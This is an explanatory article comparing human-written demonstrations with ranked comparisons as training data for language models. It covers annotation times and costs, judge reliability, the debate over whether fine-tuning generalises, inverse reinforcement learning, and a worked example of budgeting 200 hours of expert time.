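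Both studies equalised the number of examples or their simulated price. No published experiment seems to have paid the same people for equal hours of writing and judging and then compared the resulting models.

### What each label costs

Hours matter because demonstrations and comparisons can take very different amounts of time. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *onPanda*, timed three annotators on 21 prompts asking for image descriptions. The annotators either ranked four drafts by a model or edited one draft until it was good enough to train on. The table compares their average times with those from two earlier projects.

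| Task | Judging | Writing or editing |
|---|---|---|
| Short summaries (Scheurer and colleagues) | 62 seconds to compare two | 196 seconds to write one |
| Researched answers (Nakano and colleagues) | 10 minutes to compare two | 15 minutes to write one |
| Image descriptions (Yang and colleagues) | 684 seconds to rank four | 711 seconds to edit one |

Judging is much faster when a judge can take in both outputs quickly. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a simple judgement took under a minute. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), comparing two long answers to a difficult question took 419 seconds. Because judges had already read the answers carefully, marking the good and bad passages as well took only 9% longer, so it can be worth asking for the extra detail.

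Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-written demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison, so a demonstration would cost between 0.75 and 1.5 times as much as a comparison. When they simulated price ratios from 1:5 to 10:1, demonstrations were the better purchase only if the budget was small or if demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

### Good drafts and reliable judges

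Rankings are easy to collect, but they are of little use when all the drafts are bad. They can still help, but they don't show the model what a good answer looks like. In Yang and colleagues' study, only 11 of the 21 prompts had at least one draft out of four that was good enough to train on. Editing produced an acceptable answer every time, because the annotators kept going until they had one. When GPT-5.5 compared the results, the edited answers won 55% of their comparisons and the top-ranked drafts won 29%.

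The study's main purpose was to test a tool that combines writing and judging. The annotator reads a draft up to the first wrong word and replaces it, and the model then rewrites everything after that point. This took 516 seconds on average, and the results won 67% of their contests. Like DAgger, the tool has people correct the model's own mistakes. Because the model writes nearly all of the text, the corrected answers stay close to its usual style, while hand-edited ones were noticeably less predictable to it. The evidence is weak because the tool's developers ran the study, with only three annotators.

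Unreliable judges raise the price of comparisons steeply. Suppose judges independently pick the better of two drafts with probability q. After n judgements, the better draft leads by n(2q − 1) votes on average, with a standard deviation of 2√(nq(1 − q)). To keep the lead equally clear of the noise, n must grow in proportion to

4q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

This is 3 for judges who are right 75% of the time and 99 for judges who are right 55% of the time. The less accurate judges would have to make 33 times as many comparisons to give equally good evidence, which would wipe out any saving over demonstrations.

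Adding labels without checking them may not help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models, added 12 million uncurated comparisons to a smaller starting set, and performance barely improved. It improved steadily once the team curated the additional data.

### When a few examples are enough

Demonstrations have an advantage when the aim is to write like a particular person, because that person's own emails define the target and contain far more information than a few choices between drafts. A choice between two drafts conveys at most one bit. A 100-token email would convey 200 bits if each token were a choice among four equally likely options, though many of those bits would concern incidental wording.

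In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024, originally *Show, Don't Tell*), Shaikh, Lam and colleagues turn a handful of demonstrations into a large set of comparisons. They briefly fine-tune a model on the demonstrations, then have it answer the same prompts. They label each demonstration as better than the model's answers and train on these pairs with DPO. The improved model writes new answers, and the process repeats. Some pairs also rank a later version's answers above an earlier version's.

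In a test with 16 people, each person supplied four example emails, usually by editing drafts from GPT-4. They then chose between new emails without knowing which method had produced each one. The method being tested won 68.8% of its comparisons, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same emails won 55.5% and GPT-4 with the emails in its prompt won 51.6%. Prompts that the participants had written and refined won only 46.9%, so people found it easier to show what they wanted than to describe it. The team also reports needing about a tenth as many demonstrations, used this way, as pairwise preferences from the same kind of user.

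All of this depends on the demonstrations being better than the model's own work. A person's own writing is almost by definition a better example of their style than the model's imitation, but a human translation may not be better than the model's. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues always labelled the human translation as the better one, preference training made their model worse.

### Comparing the model's current outputs

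Shaikh and colleagues' experiments also show that comparisons can help much more when they include the model's latest answers. In a test on emails and blog posts by ten authors, with GPT-4 as the judge, their full method won 70.1% of its contests. When the model wrote all its answers at the start of training, the figure fell to 57.3%. The demonstrations were the same, so the gain came from using the model's current mistakes instead of its old ones.

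Fresh outputs are easy to use here because the method labels them automatically. If people have to judge them, developers need to bring the judges back repeatedly during training, and each round has to wait for the one before. A fixed set of comparisons is easier to collect and can be used to train several models. It is most likely to be good enough when the model that wrote the drafts resembles the one being trained, and when training will not change the latter much.

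### Does fine-tuning only memorise?

Another argument against demonstrations is that they teach a model to repeat specific answers, while rewards teach it something more general. Chu and colleagues tested this with a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reward training raised success under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while further fine-tuning on demonstrations lowered it to 3.4%.

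The result was starker in a navigation task, where the models learned to give directions as compass points and then had to use "left" and "right". Accuracy per step rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reward training and fell to 1.3% with fine-tuning. A model that had learned always to answer with a compass point would fail this test even if it could work out the right direction.

These rewards came from automatic checks, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about human comparisons. Chu and colleagues also fine-tuned their models before reward training, and found that they needed to do this to stabilize the answer format.

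Later work suggests the demonstrations were too uniform. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attribute much of the failure to training with one fixed set of instructions. When they varied the instructions and included worked reasoning in the demonstrations, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on their benchmarks. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) similarly points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning.

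The amount of data differed too. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that reinforcement learning typically uses eight attempts at each problem, while fine-tuning uses a single solution. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did worse, but fine-tuning on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had used, came close. Fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning after the team added about 98,000 incorrect attempts.

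The wrong solutions helped, probably because many of them contained useful steps. The larger datasets also included more of the rare methods for solving a problem, and the team found that models trained on those datasets used these methods more often on new tasks.

Hou and colleagues also found that training on solutions from a reward-trained version of the same model carried over to other subjects better than training on solutions from a larger, stronger model. The best dataset took 90% of its solutions from the reward-trained model and 10% from the larger one, and fine-tuning on it beat reward training. This shows that fine-tuning can pass on what reward training has discovered, but the reward training had to come first. No person wrote any of the solutions, so the result doesn't show that human demonstrations would generalise equally well.

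### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Developers can also use inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out from demonstrations what the demonstrators were trying to achieve, and then train a model to achieve it more fully. Suppose three drivers complete a course in 90, 80 and 70 seconds, and someone ranks the fastest first. A program that copies them will take between 70 and 90 seconds, but one that infers from the ranking that faster is better can try for 60. Shaikh and colleagues credit Brown and colleagues (2019) with first showing that ranked demonstrations can take a system beyond its demonstrators.

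Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, applied a similar idea to language models without any ranking. They train a classifier to tell two groups of texts apart. If the groups are equally large and come from distributions P_A and P_B, an ideal classifier gives text y this probability of belonging to group A:

D(y) = P_A(y) / (P_A(y) + P_B(y))

Therefore, log[D(y) / (1 − D(y))] = log[P_A(y) / P_B(y)], which is high for texts typical of group A and can serve as a reward.

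Sun and van der Schaar use texts by the fine-tuned model as group A and texts by the same model before fine-tuning as group B. The two groups should differ mainly in what the model learned from the demonstrations. If group A were the demonstrations themselves and group B the model's own texts, the classifier might reward superficial habits, such as a demonstrator's favourite verbs.

If developers optimise this reward with the usual KL penalty, starting from the fine-tuned model, the best trade-off is

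P\*(y) ∝ P_tuned(y) × [P_tuned(y) / P_before(y)]^(1/β)

The model therefore moves further in the direction that fine-tuning had already taken it. If fine-tuning had raised the share of polite replies from 20% to 50%, this step with β = 1 would raise it to 80%, even if the demonstrators were polite only 60% of the time. But if fine-tuning had also made replies needlessly long, the same step would make them longer still.

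The experiments used about 68,000 demonstrations by GPT-4 and scored the results with public reward models. With plain fine-tuning, a small model scored higher than GPT-4 on a harmlessness task but not on a helpfulness task. Sun and van der Schaar suggest that harmless replies are less varied and so easier to imitate. GPT-4 also declined to answer some of the test questions, which may have lowered the score the small model had to beat.

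When the inferred reward was used to pick the best of many answers, the chosen answers beat the fine-tuned model's ordinary answers 93% of the time on helpfulness and 68% on harmlessness, with GPT-4 as judge. The inferred reward did about as well as a reward model trained on comparisons, winning more often on harmlessness and less often on helpfulness. GPT-4 had also written the demonstrations, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own.

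Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, keep the demonstrations in group A but let the classifier see only eight features of each text, including its length, its topics, and ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness by another language model. They also retrain the classifier as the model improves. The demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, despite the paper's title. A 3-billion-parameter model beat its original version this often, leaving out ties:

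| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| Inferred reward only | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then inferred reward | 85.8% | 65.5% |

With few demonstrations, inferring a reward was more useful than copying the text. With many, combining the two worked best. Training the fine-tuned model simply to maximise the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings reduced its win rate to 73.8%, so the demonstrations supplied information about how to balance the two qualities. The ratings still added judgement from outside the demonstrations, and nobody compared the trained model with GPT-5.1 itself.

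A reward can also combine the skills of several flawed demonstrators. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that developers know roughly how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance. They keep only the rewards that are consistent with every demonstrator's shortfall. In one test, five simulated demonstrators could each use just one of five arithmetic tools correctly. A reward inferred from all five ranked a perfect answer above a nearly perfect one 75% of the time, compared with 64% for a reward inferred from one. The team tested only whether the reward could rank answers, and did not train a model with it. Developers may also find it hard in practice to know how far short each demonstrator falls.

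### Spending 200 hours of expert time

Suppose a team has 200 hours (720,000 seconds) of expert time and wants a model to write detailed answers in a specialised field. Suppose also that experts take 20 minutes to write an answer, that ranking and editing take as long as they did in Yang and colleagues' study, and that drafts are good enough to train on as often as they were there.

| Work | Time per prompt | Result of 200 hours |
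|---|---|---|
| Write an answer | 1,200 seconds | 600 answers |
| Edit one draft | 711 seconds | about 1,010 answers |
| Rank four drafts | 684 seconds | about 1,050 rankings, of which 550 include an acceptable draft |

Each ranking of four drafts contains six pairs, so the last option yields about 6,300 comparisons. It also yields 550 acceptable answers to use as demonstrations, nearly as many as the experts could have written. These would come disproportionately from easy prompts, but ranking still looks like the better use of the experts' time if their rankings are reliable.

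If the model is worse, the experts should write or edit answers instead of ranking them. If only one prompt in 50 produced an acceptable draft, 200 hours of ranking would yield 21 good answers. The experts should also write or edit if the model has only been pretrained, because it first has to learn the format, and 600 examples is within the range where Raghavendra and colleagues found that demonstrations alone worked best.

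The case for comparisons is stronger for short summaries. At Scheurer and colleagues' speeds, the team could write about 3,700 summaries or make about 11,600 comparisons in 200 hours. Both numbers are well above 1,000, so the team might spend 20 hours writing 370 summaries and the other 180 making about 10,500 comparisons.

The team can find out which case it is in by having two experts each rank drafts for the same 30 prompts, which would take about 11 hours in total. This would show roughly how often the model writes something acceptable and how often the experts agree. If they agree little more often than chance, the team should find out why before buying thousands more rankings. The experts may only need clearer instructions. But if they want different things, the team has to decide whose standard the model should follow, and demonstrations by the people it chooses would teach that standard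 more directly.
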